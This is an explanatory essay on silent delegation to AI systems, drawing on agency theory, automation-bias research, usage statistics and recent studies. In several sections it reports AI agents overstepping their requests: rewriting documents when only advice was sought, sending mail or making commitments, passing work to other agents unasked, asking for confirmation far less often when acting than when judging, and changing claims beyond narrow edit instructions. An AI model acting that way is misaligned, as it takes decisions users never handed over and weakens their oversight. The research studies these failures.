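# Silent delegation to AI systems and when human judgment stops being exercised

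## What does it mean to hand a decision to an AI system?

Delegation means letting another party make a decision on one's behalf, or carry out a task that involves decisions. Most of its vocabulary comes from law, economics and the study of organisations, where people delegate to other people. Now that chatbots and writing assistants are in ordinary office use, the other party is often software. Silent delegation occurs when an AI system makes a decision that its user never knowingly handed over. For example, when it rewrites a paragraph or picks a statistical method, it settles things that the user may not have thought of as decisions.

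Whether a person knowingly handed over a decision is a separate question from whether anyone still exercised judgment on it, though people often treat the two as one. Exercising judgment here means weighing the reasons for and against an option oneself, so that the outcome could have been different. A manager who tells an assistant to pick a hotel has knowingly delegated the choice and may never think about it again. An editor who finds a change she did not ask for, and thinks it over before keeping it, has exercised judgment on a decision she never handed over.

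### Delegation between people

In law, an agency relationship begins when two people agree that one (the agent) will act for the other (the principal) and under the principal's control. The agent must then act only for the principal's benefit. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), which sets out this definition, points out that software gives no such agreement. The legal definition therefore does not cover an "AI agent", which in computing means roughly a system that takes actions towards a goal.

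Economists have focused more on what delegation costs. Jensen and Meckling (1976) described a principal who engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority over decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their account to AI. The principal gains the agent's time and expertise but pays for monitoring, and the agent spends something on assurances of good conduct, which economists call bonding. There is still a residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent's decisions differ from the ones the principal would have made. With AI systems, this loss arises partly because the principal cannot write down her objective completely, and partly because the system may act on information that she never sees and would have rejected, such as a claim on a vendor's web page. Incentive pay, the usual way to align a human manager with the principal's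 interests, does not work on software, so the principal has to rely on human review and built-in limits on what the system can do.

Review takes time, and a principal who has too little of it can keep the right to decide while losing control of the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave this a precise form. They separated formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. In their model an agent proposes a project and the principal may overrule him. Her expected payoff is

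*u* = *E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − *g*(*E*)

Here *E* is the probability that she has informed herself about the options, *g*(*E*) is the burden on her of doing so, and *B* is the value to her of her preferred project. The probability that the agent has informed himself is *e*, and *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of *B* that she can expect if his favourite goes through. The first term covers the case where she knows the options and picks her favourite. The second covers the case where only he knows them and she accepts his proposal. Accepting is sensible because *α* is above zero and an uninformed choice of her own could turn out much worse.

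The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. Suppose the principal is busy and the agent is diligent, so that *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9. She makes 20% of the choices and he makes 72%; in the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. She had the formal right to overrule him every time. Aghion and Tirole saw some benefit in this arrangement, because an agent who is unlikely to be overruled has more reason to gather information. Their principal also knows that she has a proposal to consider, whereas delegation becomes silent when a person doesn't know even that.

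### Intelligent delegation and the zone of indifference

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind drew on this older work to describe how people and AI systems should hand tasks to one another. They define intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task, which also involves transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, setting clear roles and boundaries, making the intent clear, and having some way to establish trust between the parties. This definition describes delegation done well, and much everyday delegation to AI meets almost none of its conditions. The user types a short request with nothing about boundaries or who is accountable for the result.

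Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a zone of indifference. Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, described it in 1938 as the range of orders an employee accepts without consciously questioning the authority behind them. Barnard argued that the zone widens as the rewards of the job outweigh its burdens. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and system instructions define the zone for current AI models, which comply with any request that does not trigger a hard rule. They worry most about long chains, in which one system passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third, so that a small misunderstanding of what the first person wanted is carried through the whole chain. They propose adding deliberate friction, so that a system notices when a request is permissible but ambiguous, and then queries it or asks a human to check.

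Both accounts apply the zone to the person who takes orders, but it seems reasonable to apply it to the person who gives them too. Anyone who works with an assistant has a range of changes they accept without thought, such as commas, spelling and, for some people, the order of sentences. A rewritten page mixes changes inside that range with changes well outside it, and the two can look alike.

### Carrying out a task and making the judgment calls inside it

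A judgment call is a decision with more than one defensible answer, so the choice depends on the values, priors or experience of whoever makes it. Execution is the rest of the work, where the instruction or the facts already determine what counts as right. Most tasks contain both. Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks by several features, of which subjectivity comes closest to this distinction. Success in designing a compelling logo, for example, is a matter of preference, and they expect a human to keep specifying what is wanted. Verifiability also matters, since a mathematical proof is much easier to check than the result of open-ended research. The breadth of the request matters too, because a broader instruction leaves the recipient to break down more of the task alone and make more choices while doing so.

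An analyst writes a two-page report recommending that her city close a job-training programme. She asks an AI assistant to "tidy up" the draft, and it returns a clean copy with three kinds of change.

- It corrects the grammar, so that "the figures shows" becomes "the figures show". This is execution. The rules of English fix the answer and the meaning stays where it was.
- It drops a caveat, the sentence "These figures cover only the programme's first year." This is a judgment call. One careful writer would cut the sentence as clutter in so short a paper, and another would hold that nobody can weigh the recommendation without it.
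- It changes "closing the programme may save money" to "closing the programme will save money". This is also a judgment call, about how much confidence the evidence supports and how bad it would be to turn out wrong. (If the evidence plainly could not support "will", the change would simply be an error. Suppose that it leaves some room.)

The recommendation has not changed, but the case for it now looks stronger than the one the analyst wrote, and a councillor who reads the clean copy cannot tell. The assistant's lean, the option an AI system favours on a judgment call, was towards shorter and more confident prose. If the analyst keeps the new wording because the assistant favoured it, she is deferring to the assistant, whether or not she noticed the change. If she notices "will", checks her figures and decides they support it, she has exercised judgment and the sentence is hers, even though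 she never asked for the change.

### Suggestions, edits and agents that act

How easily she notices depends partly on the form the help takes. With a suggestion, the assistant might put "consider 'will'" in the margin, and the draft stays as it is until she changes it. An automated edit is a change that the system itself makes to the text, code, image or file, whether or not anyone requested it. The new wording stands unless she removes it. An agent could go further by finishing the report and emailing it to the council committee. Tomašev and colleagues use almost the same example to illustrate reversibility: one can throw away a drafted email but not recall a sent one, and they want stricter controls on sending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the right to act as a matter of degree. Granting the system more of it saves the principal reviewing time but increases the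 number of things that can go wrong.

The form of a product seems to affect how much people leave to an AI system, even on similar work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rated the autonomy of the company's AI model, Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5 across 31 kinds of output. Calculations, translations and question-answering rated lowest, and apps, websites, games and presentations rated highest. For 26 of the 31, the rating was higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in its chat and Cowork products. The gap persisted when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. One prompt can be long and detailed, and people who write blog posts in a coding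 tool may be unusual, but fewer exchanges still give a person fewer chances to object.

### Older research on people who supervise machines

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, such as a spell-checker's wrong correction. It also produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem, such as a misspelling, because the system failed to flag it. In one aviation study, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut off an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle.

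Complacency is a related failure of attention. People detect fewer malfunctions when a machine runs a process than when they run it by hand. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that identified conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when controllers worked manually. Practice does not cure complacency, and a reliable machine tends to make it worse, because a long run without failures gives people little reason to check.

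In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's skills then fade from disuse, although an emergency calls for more skill than usual. Even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge also identified a difficulty that training cannot remove. If a plant installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for a decision, the person who must judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable has "an impossible task".

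Much of this research concerns questions with a verifiable answer, such as whether the engine has failed. A judgment call cannot be checked in the same way, so the older error rates do not apply directly to the analyst and her report. Writers on language models use a newer term, cognitive surrender, for adopting an AI system's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces one's own judgment.

### How common it is

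People now commonly ask AI systems for advice and hand them work. *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of research on the chatbot, reports that 49% of messages seek advice or information and 40% ask ChatGPT to perform a task. Among work messages, the share asking for a task rises to 56%. Writing makes up about 40% of work messages, and two-thirds of all writing requests ask ChatGPT to modify text the user supplies. The analyst's request to tidy up a draft is therefore close to typical.

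How much people hand over outright is harder to measure. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025, "directive" conversations, in which users delegate complete tasks to Claude, rose from 27% to 39%. The movement toward delegation had reversed by November 2025, when Anthropic classed 45% of conversations on its chat site as automated, down four percentage points, and 52% as augmented, meaning that the person and the model worked together. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* gives 53% augmented for February 2026. No two of these figures are enough to establish a trend, and they exclude the agent products.

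They also measure requests, not whether the user weighed the reply, and evidence about the latter is thin. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" only for cases in which someone adopts an AI recommendation into a consequential decision with limited checking, limited comparison of alternatives or reduced deliberation. This definition depends more on scrutiny than on whether the person knowingly hands over the decision, so it would exclude someone who openly delegates a decision and then checks the result carefully. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno conclude that nobody can yet say how widespread the behaviour is, because most studies examine intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use instead of observing what people do.

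Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even the non-technical staff half of their working week. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this volume of work makes it hard to keep *E* high. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that the company could be a leading indicator for the wider economy, though a firm that builds these agents and has reorganised its work around them is very different from the average office.

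## When is a decision delegated silently rather than explicitly?

The analyst who asked an assistant to tidy up her draft knew she was handing over some work, but she didn't know that it included deciding how confident her report should sound. Although she asked for the task, whether she delegated that decision silently depends on what she knew about the decision itself. Three tests distinguish most silent delegations from explicit ones.

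- Knowledge: did she know, at the time, that there was a decision of this kind to make?
- Choice: did she choose to let the system make it, when she could have kept it for herself?
- Recovery: could she have found out what the system decided and taken the decision back before it mattered, without unreasonable effort?

Delegation is explicit when the person passes both the knowledge test and the choice test. If she fails the knowledge test, she cannot have chosen to delegate, so the delegation is silent. It is still silent if she could have found and reversed the change, because she never knowingly handed over the decision. Being able to find and reverse the change does affect how long the delegation stays silent and how much damage it can do.

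A person can also know that software makes a decision without having chosen to delegate it. When an employer installs software to rank a clerk's cases, the clerk knows that the software sets the order, but the employer delegated that decision without asking her.

None of the three tests concerns whether anyone weighed the options. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) instead separates consultation, in which people take suggestions but keep full control of the final decision, from delegation, which includes letting an AI system's output stand without revision. That suits an experiment, where researchers can easily record whether someone accepted an answer. As a general definition, it does not distinguish an editor who reads a suggested sentence closely and finds nothing to change from one who never looked.

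Definitions that rely on the user's reaction have a different weakness because they miss delegation the user never discovers. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes "delegation fidelity", meaning the match that users perceive between the terms they believe they set and the behaviour they later experience. A user who never discovers a change will perceive a perfect match. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they objected to unauthorised action rather than incorrect output. That is a good reason to distinguish the handover of a decision from the quality of the result, but a definition based on regret would still miss actions the user never found out about.

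### Five cases

| Case | Knowledge | Choice | Recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrequested edit | No | No | Yes, if the software marks its changes | Silent |
| An unflagged choice inside a requested task | Of the task only | Of the task only | Sometimes, from a log or the working | Silent |
| An AI recommendation later remembered as one's own idea | Yes, at the time | Yes, if she adopted it without weighing it | Less and less as memory fades | Explicit, or no delegation at all |
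| An approval given unread | Of the approval, not of the contents | Of the approval, not of the contents | Usually, until the approval takes effect | Explicit for the checking, silent for the contents |
| A colleague's undisclosed use of AI | No | She chose the colleague, not the AI system | Only if he tells her | Silent for her, explicit for him |

The plainest case of silent delegation is an edit the user didn't request. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents departing from users' expectations and found 6,623 instances. In one, a user wanted advice on a document, and the agent began rewriting sections of it. Work outside the requested task made up 7.5% of the instances, and departures from an expected or agreed course of action made up another 11.5%. These figures don't measure how often agents do this, because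 they come from people who noticed a problem and were annoyed enough to write about it.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who tended to rate a type of failure as more severe the harder they expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across 23 types). People may therefore be least able to recover from the failures they consider most severe. One participant did recover by listing every change an agent had made to some code, discarding them all and redoing the fix by hand. This required some technical skill, and the participant first had to think to check the changes.

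When an agent makes an unflagged choice, the person has still asked for something, and that request gave the agent some discretion over the method, as Mittal and colleagues point out. Suppose the analyst asks an agent how much the training programme raised participants' earnings, and the agent leaves out everyone who quit halfway. There are arguments for and against leaving them out, and the choice could reverse her recommendation. If she had written "treat the dropouts as you think best", she would have delegated the choice explicitly, and she might have received the same figure. The tests therefore have to apply to each decision, or at least each kind of decision, rather than to the whole task.

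People may knowingly take an idea from an AI and later remember it as their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with short ideas on problems such as plastic in the oceans, then wrote a sentence on each. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they used it for ideas, they could only paste and trim its words, so the source was clear at the time. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said where each idea had come from. They were right 92.4% of the time when both idea and sentence were their own, 79.3% when both were the chatbot's, and 37.7%, worse than a coin toss, when the idea was the chatbot's and the sentence theirs. Participants saw only the sentences and not the original ideas, so they may have recognised their own prose and assumed the idea was theirs too. People rereading an old report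 could make the same mistake, since they also usually see only the finished text.

Forgetting that an idea came from an AI system does not make the original handover silent, because the person knew the source when she took the idea. She may not have delegated anything. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes choosing an advisor to consult from authorising it to act, and someone who weighs a suggestion and adopts it has only consulted. But if she later believes the idea was hers, she can't reconsider her reliance on the system or tell a reader about it. If the same system suggests the idea again, she might count that as independent support.

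Approving a document unread mixes explicit and silent delegation. A manager who approves a ten-page memo without opening it knows she is relying on the person or AI system that wrote it, so she delegates the checking explicitly. But she delegates a judgment call in the memo silently if she had no idea it contained calls of that kind. She exercises no judgment on the contents in either case. Courts and regulators have their own tests for whether such a signature counts as a decision.

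The same delegation can be explicit for one person and silent for another, as in the colleague's case. The analyst asks a colleague what he thinks about the dropouts, and he pastes her question into a chatbot and sends back the answer under his name. He chose to delegate to the chatbot, but she let him decide and doesn't know that an AI system settled the question. If he thought the answer through and agreed with it, she still got his judgment, which is what she asked for. If he didn't, she is relying on a judgment that nobody exercised, and she can't tell which happened. Agents can also delegate without their users knowing. Mittal and colleagues include a category for agents that pass work to other agents beyond what the user authorised, though it accounted for only 0.6% of the instances.

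### Authority from defaults and broad consent

Explicit delegation can still be bad, for example when it has no limits or cannot be undone. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) proposes five conditions that delegation to an AI system must meet to be compatible with human agency, and pairs each with a typical failure.

- Authorisation means that users determine which activities they delegate and can change or withdraw the permission. It fails when authority arises from default settings or broad consent, without meaningful control by the user.
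- Bounded scope requires clear limits, such as a spending cap. The failure is activity that spreads beyond what the user first understood or authorised.
- Under intelligible oversight, users can reconstruct what the system did, why, and on what authority. Long chains of delegation can become too opaque for that.
- Contestability is the ability to interrupt, revise or reverse what the system does. It fails when actions become difficult or impossible to contest once the system has carried them out.
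- Preservation of practical capacities means that people stay involved enough to supervise and judge. Here the failure is gradual, as processes that run constantly in the background leave them less and less to do.

Authorisation covers the knowledge and choice tests, and oversight and contestability together cover recovery. If an update to the analyst's word processor switches on automatic rewriting "for clarity" and she clicks through the new terms, she has formally consented. Mateescu argues that passive use or acceptance of a platform's generic conditions cannot legitimately create delegation, because authority to act for someone has to come from that person's intentions. The analyst had no such intention because she did not know about the rewriting.

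A default setting can be good for a user even if she never delegated the decision. A software company may be right that every product needs defaults, that most users would approve of the ones it chose, and that nobody wants to answer a long list of questions before starting work. But the setting becomes the user's choice when she learns what it does and leaves it on.

Permissions raise a similar problem even when users grant them deliberately. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, permission to edit a folder covers every edit in it, including edits nobody wanted. Users also need to be able to revise permissions they have already granted. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that most of the five commercial agents it examined allowed this,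 but few of the 21 research papers and open-source systems did.

Mateescu has the least evidence for the condition about human capacities. The main support is a survey of 666 people in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. This kind of survey cannot show whether the AI use or the weaker critical thinking came first, and Mateescu acknowledges that the survey did not study agents. Still, the condition covers a case that the other four miss, in which a person authorises every step, knowingly and within limits, but ends up unable to judge any of it.

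### How much judgment goes with the task

Two people can delegate the same task equally openly but give up very different amounts of judgment. In *From delegation to moral abdication*, Mühlhoff (2026) classifies uses of language models by how much judgment the user delegates and how much epistemic control the user retains, meaning control over the knowledge the model draws on when it answers. Mühlhoff argues that uses that look alike on the screen can differ greatly on these two dimensions, and that sorting them by sector or type of task misses this.

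Grading, one of Mühlhoff's two case studies, is an example. A teacher could give a model her own list of six points and ask which of them each essay mentions. She would still control the knowledge base and decide what each point is worth. Or she could paste in the essays and ask for a grade from A to F. The model's training would then determine what counts as good work, and she could not say what standards it applied. Both methods produce a column of results, and if the school's software has a button marked "grading support", she may never see which one she is using.

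Mühlhoff calls prompts "delegation artifacts" because they show how thinking and value judgments are divided between the user and the system. Whatever an instruction doesn't specify is left to the model. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a related idea to real conversations. Its examples of moderate delegation include a user who repeatedly asks what to do, typically three or more times, and receives specific actions instead of help thinking the choice through. Another is a dating profile or personal message that the AI system wrote without substantive input from the user.

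The second case study is a 2025 review of contracts for possible termination at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), told a model to flag any contract not "directly supporting patient care". The news organisation ProPublica obtained the prompts. They did not define "core medical/benefits" or explain how to tell whether a price was reasonable. They also did not define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), although contracts related to it were to be cancelled. Each gap required a judgment, which the model made. It flagged internet service for offices as too remote from patient care. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, after failing to extract any details from the contract.

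Epistemic control was weak too. The model received only about the first 2,500 words of each document, and its output listed roughly 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, though ProPublica found that some were worth as little as $35,000. According to Tech Policy Press, DOGE staff delegated even more judgment at the US humanities endowment, where they pasted in descriptions of hundreds of grants with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

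A prompt is good evidence of how much judgment its writer handed over, but poor evidence of whether the writer did so knowingly. Someone who leaves "DEI" undefined may have decided to trust the model's reading, or may never have noticed that the term needed interpreting. The prompt also can't show what happened afterwards. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and Lavingia told ProPublica that none was ended "without human review". A department spokesman described multiple reviews by contracting experts and senior staff. But employees said the process was so opaque that they could not see who made the final decisions, so it is hard to know whether anyone considered them carefully.

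Even a careful reviewer might not have judged the terms in which a decision was made. *The Decision No One Authored* calls these terms the "evaluative frame" and distinguishes authoring them from controlling a system's operation. An official could have overruled the model on every contract while accepting without thought that direct patient care was the right thing to ask about.

Mühlhoff concludes that language models should remain tools, and that their users should control the underlying knowledge, judge independently and be able to justify the outcome. Anything less risks becoming "moral abdication". This standard is stricter than requiring delegation to be explicit. Most people who ask a chatbot to pick a restaurant don't meet it, yet they don't seem to have abdicated any moral responsibility. The standard seems better suited to grades and contracts, where someone else bears the result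 and may ask for reasons.

### Staff, spelling checkers and tacit delegation

A definition of silent delegation should exclude the routine decisions that people hand over without saying so, because otherwise it would cover most of office life and be too broad to be useful. For example, a manager's assistant decides which calls to put through, though no one ever wrote a rule for it, and a spelling checker changes "teh" to "the" without giving the writer any reasonable cause for complaint.

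The manager and the writer are delegating tacitly, not silently. Delegation is tacit when a person has not said what she is handing over, and silent when she does not know what she is handing over. The manager knows that her assistant screens calls, could say so if asked, and would soon hear about it if he turned away a friend. The writer knows that the checker corrects spelling, has left it on, and can see what it did. Both pass all three tests for the kind of decision they have delegated, even if neither thinks about the individual calls or words.

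A harder version of the objection is that good assistants also do things their employers never thought of, and their employers are glad. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a benchmark of paired scenarios that differ in a single feature, provides some support for this. In one pair, an agent is about to move a meeting. The user has asked for the move in one version, and only for a list of calendar conflicts in the other. Across twelve such pairs, human annotators voted for the agent to go ahead 80.6% of the time when the user had requested the action and 52.8% of the time when the user had not. There were only three annotators, all computer-science students, but they were evidently comfortable with agents acting on a good deal of unstated authority.

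However, the annotators could see the proposed action before they voted. Their votes suggest that many unrequested actions would be welcome, but they aren't evidence that the user had delegated those actions. Unstated authority is also tolerable among people partly because a sensible assistant asks when unsure. AI models do this less reliably than their stated judgments suggest. When the ten models in the study judged proposed actions, they were far stricter than the annotators about unrequested ones. When they carried out tasks themselves with simulated tools, each chose to ask less often than it had when judging. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

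### "Handle my inbox"

Broad instructions are a more serious difficulty because the person deliberately delegated something. Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, a contribution to a European Commission discussion platform, describes a user who tells an agent to handle her inbox for the week. The agent sorts messages and drafts replies, then judges one message urgent and sends an answer that commits her to a meeting, a payment or a public position. Valente calls the agent's place between the person and the world "interposition". This is the purpose of having an agent, but it becomes a problem when the user remains the official author of decisions she did not make.

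She authorised much of what followed from her instruction, though perhaps not all of it. People give broad instructions so that they won't have to hear about the details, and an adult who says "handle it" has accepted some surprises. If she knew that the agent could send mail and that some replies would make appointments, then she explicitly delegated the appointments, including the ones she dislikes.

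But a broad instruction explicitly delegates only the kinds of decision she had in mind. One way to find the limit is to imagine asking her beforehand what she was handing over. She would probably mention sorting, routine replies and perhaps meetings. If she would not have thought of a promise to pay a supplier, the agent's power to make one came from the wording of her request, not from a decision she made. Valente would set the boundary by four properties of the action: whether the user can undo it, how large its consequences are, how much it expresses who the user is, and whether there is time for a human to review it.

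None of the four measures what the user knew, but they are sensible guides to where an agent should stop presuming. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* drew a similar boundary, giving the agent wide latitude in low-stakes work but wanting to confirm actions that were irreversible or visible to other people. The models that Pochampally tested only partly matched this pattern. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which they went ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, but making the result visible to others had almost no effect. The twelve pairs for each feature came from just three families of scenario, though.

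Valente goes further and argues for a "non-delegable core" of actions, such as ending an important relationship or signing a binding contract, that no agent should perform on its own even with the user's consent. This limit would cover explicit delegation too, so it doesn't help identify the silent kind. A man who knowingly tells an agent to write and send his resignation has delegated explicitly, even if the choice seems foolish.

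### Decisions too small to list

Nobody can list every small decision in advance. A page of prose contains hundreds, and a user who had to approve each one would do better to write the page herself. Some of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected were about agents that asked when they should have proceeded, although survey participants rated this among the least severe failures, at 1.9 out of 5. Valente warns that constant requests for approval lead to rubber-stamping. Worse, a request can be designed so that refusing is impractical. The user then technically authorises the action but the agent effectively decides, so the approval should not pass the choice test.

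A standing rule lets people decide many cases in advance, but they may not use it that way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants could set rules before the agent started work. For most rules they chose "ask", which returned the decisions to them later, and they then approved many actions outside their original requests. They may have been unwilling or unable to commit in advance. The obstacle does not seem to be that models ignore rules, since three models followed a written policy almost perfectly when Pochampally gave them one.

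The definition requires the person to know what kinds of decision she is handing over, not to list each one. A few words can be enough, as when an author tells a copy-editor to fix the grammar and leave the argument alone. Decisions that neither of them foresaw have to be recovered afterwards. If an agent reports "I left out the 140 people who quit", it has still made a decision that nobody gave it, but the analyst can now take that decision back.

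No test will settle exactly how broadly to describe a kind of decision. "Style" plainly includes commas, but writers would disagree about whether it includes changing "may save money" to "will save money", which some would call a change of substance. Knowledge also comes in degrees. A user who suspects that her summaries leave out awkward details, and prefers not to check, is somewhere between knowing and not knowing. Recovery depends on how much effort one may fairly expect, since a complete log of an agent's actions is little help to someone with ten minutes to read it. Even Pochampally's annotators, who had the action in front of them, split two to one on 70 of the 149 scenarios where they reached a majority. Some users, if asked beforehand whether a particular choice was included, would have had no answer because they had never thought about it.

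## How do AI systems come to settle decisions nobody handed them?

AI systems often make decisions nobody handed them because a request left something unspecified and the model had to fill it in. A model may also change more than the user asked it to, and some software alters or suggests content without any request because the company behind it designed it to.

### Requests with gaps in them

Finished work is more specific than the request for it. If the analyst asks for a chart of participants' earnings by district, the chart needs an order for the districts, a starting point for the axis and some treatment of participants whose earnings weren't recorded. A human assistant would fill most of these gaps without comment and perhaps ask about the missing earnings. A model can ask too, but first it has to recognise that the gap matters.

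Agents recognise some gaps in their instructions more easily than others. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on incomplete instructions for running software systems. The agents tended to ask when the target was missing, because an agent that can see several failed workspaces can ask which one the user means. The analyst's dropouts are a harder case because nothing on the screen lists the ways to treat them. The agent would have to notice that leaving them out was optional before it could ask.

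The product a model runs in also affects how often it asks the user questions. The small model Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, as in OpenCode, a rival tool. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* conjectures that this is because Codex gives the model a dedicated way to ask the user a question. When agents stopped without acting, they either asked a question or left the task undone without saying so, and almost never refused outright.

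Getting a model to ask the right number of questions is hard. According to *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on code generation, methods that let the model decide whether to ask often fail to ask necessary questions. Another method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several versions of a program and bases its questions on differences in how they behave. It asks many unnecessary questions, presumably because programs can differ in ways that nobody cares about.

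Training seems to help. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether a question was needed on about 84% of all instructions, vague and complete. But a benchmark of vague instructions tests whether an agent notices vagueness, and most people would not see the analyst's request for an earnings figure as vague. Even an agent told to ask keeps some discretion. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), coding agents question a simulated client and are instructed to clarify matters such as the program's inputs and outputs. They still choose what else to ask and when to stop, so they decide which other decisions go back to the client.

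### Edits that go further than the request

A language model that edits a paragraph often writes the whole paragraph out again, so it can change sentences that the user wanted left alone.

An AI system can settle decisions nobody handed it even when its instructions are narrow, as Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and had revised after comments from an expert. They gave the same first drafts and comments to three of the smaller commercial models: gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku. Some prompts asked for a general revision, while others asked the model to fix the grammar without changing the content, or to make only necessary corrections. The researchers could then compare the models' revisions with the students'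 own.

The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved their essays' embeddings slightly, in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, including when the prompt asked only for grammar or minimal edits. When asked for minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, whereas the students' revisions typically changed the proportions of such word types by less than 5%.

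One student concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". When asked to correct the grammar, claude-haiku dropped "perhaps", added a condition about introducing the cars efficiently, and reversed the comparison so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. Dropping "perhaps" settles a judgment call, much like changing "may" to "will" in the analyst's report. The reversed comparison is simply a mistake that leaves a sentence that barely makes sense.

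The measurements are less conclusive than the example. Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning, so a large shift doesn't prove that an essay now makes a different claim. The evidence about changed conclusions is qualitative. The models were also given the expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence, so a model told to fix only the grammar had conflicting guidance. This conflict probably doesn't fully explain the models' drift, because the comments seem to have reduced it. Larger models may follow a narrow instruction more closely.

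Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Among people who had a model write much of the essay, the share who took a neutral position was 69% higher than among people who had no AI. People who used the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays similar to those of the group without it. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, and those with weaker opinions may have left more of the writing to it.

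A second model can miss these changes. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) took scientific passages on 80 topics and changed how certain, frequent or precise one claim was in each. Four models judged whether the meaning had survived, first with the change on its own and then with the same altered sentence inside a broader rewrite. The rewrite raised wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model. A short checklist of the claims' commitments cut them by 24 to 76 points. The models could evidently detect a "may" that had become a "will", but often failed to when the surrounding prose had changed too.

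### What happens over many edits

Changes like these can build up when a document passes through a model repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The three Microsoft researchers built it from pairs of opposite instructions. In one pair, a model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then, in a new session, merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could mark the work without an answer key. Ten such round trips make a chain of 20 edits. The score after *k* edits is

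RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ⸝₂)

Here *s* is the original document, *ŝ*ₖ⸝₂ is the version that comes back after *k*/2 round trips, and sim is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Each domain has its own measure of similarity. For a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, while rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't change it.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. After 20 edits, the leading models of the time scored 80.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 71.5% (GPT 5.4). These three corrupted about 25% of document content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Python code held up best, and 17 of the 19 models returned it essentially intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98%, the researchers' threshold for being ready for delegated work, in only 11 of the 52 domains.

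About 80% of the total loss came from occasional round trips that lost at least ten points each. Between these failures, a model might return the document almost perfectly, so a user who found nothing wrong in the first few edits could easily conclude that she no longer needed to check. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it, which is harder to spot because every row of the ledger is still there.

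When four models were given tools to read files, write files and run code, they lost a further 6 points on average. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to longer inputs, which are known to make models less reliable. The models took in two to five times as much input with tools. The tasks also required understanding the text, so a short program alone could not complete them, and the models wrote files directly more often than they ran code.

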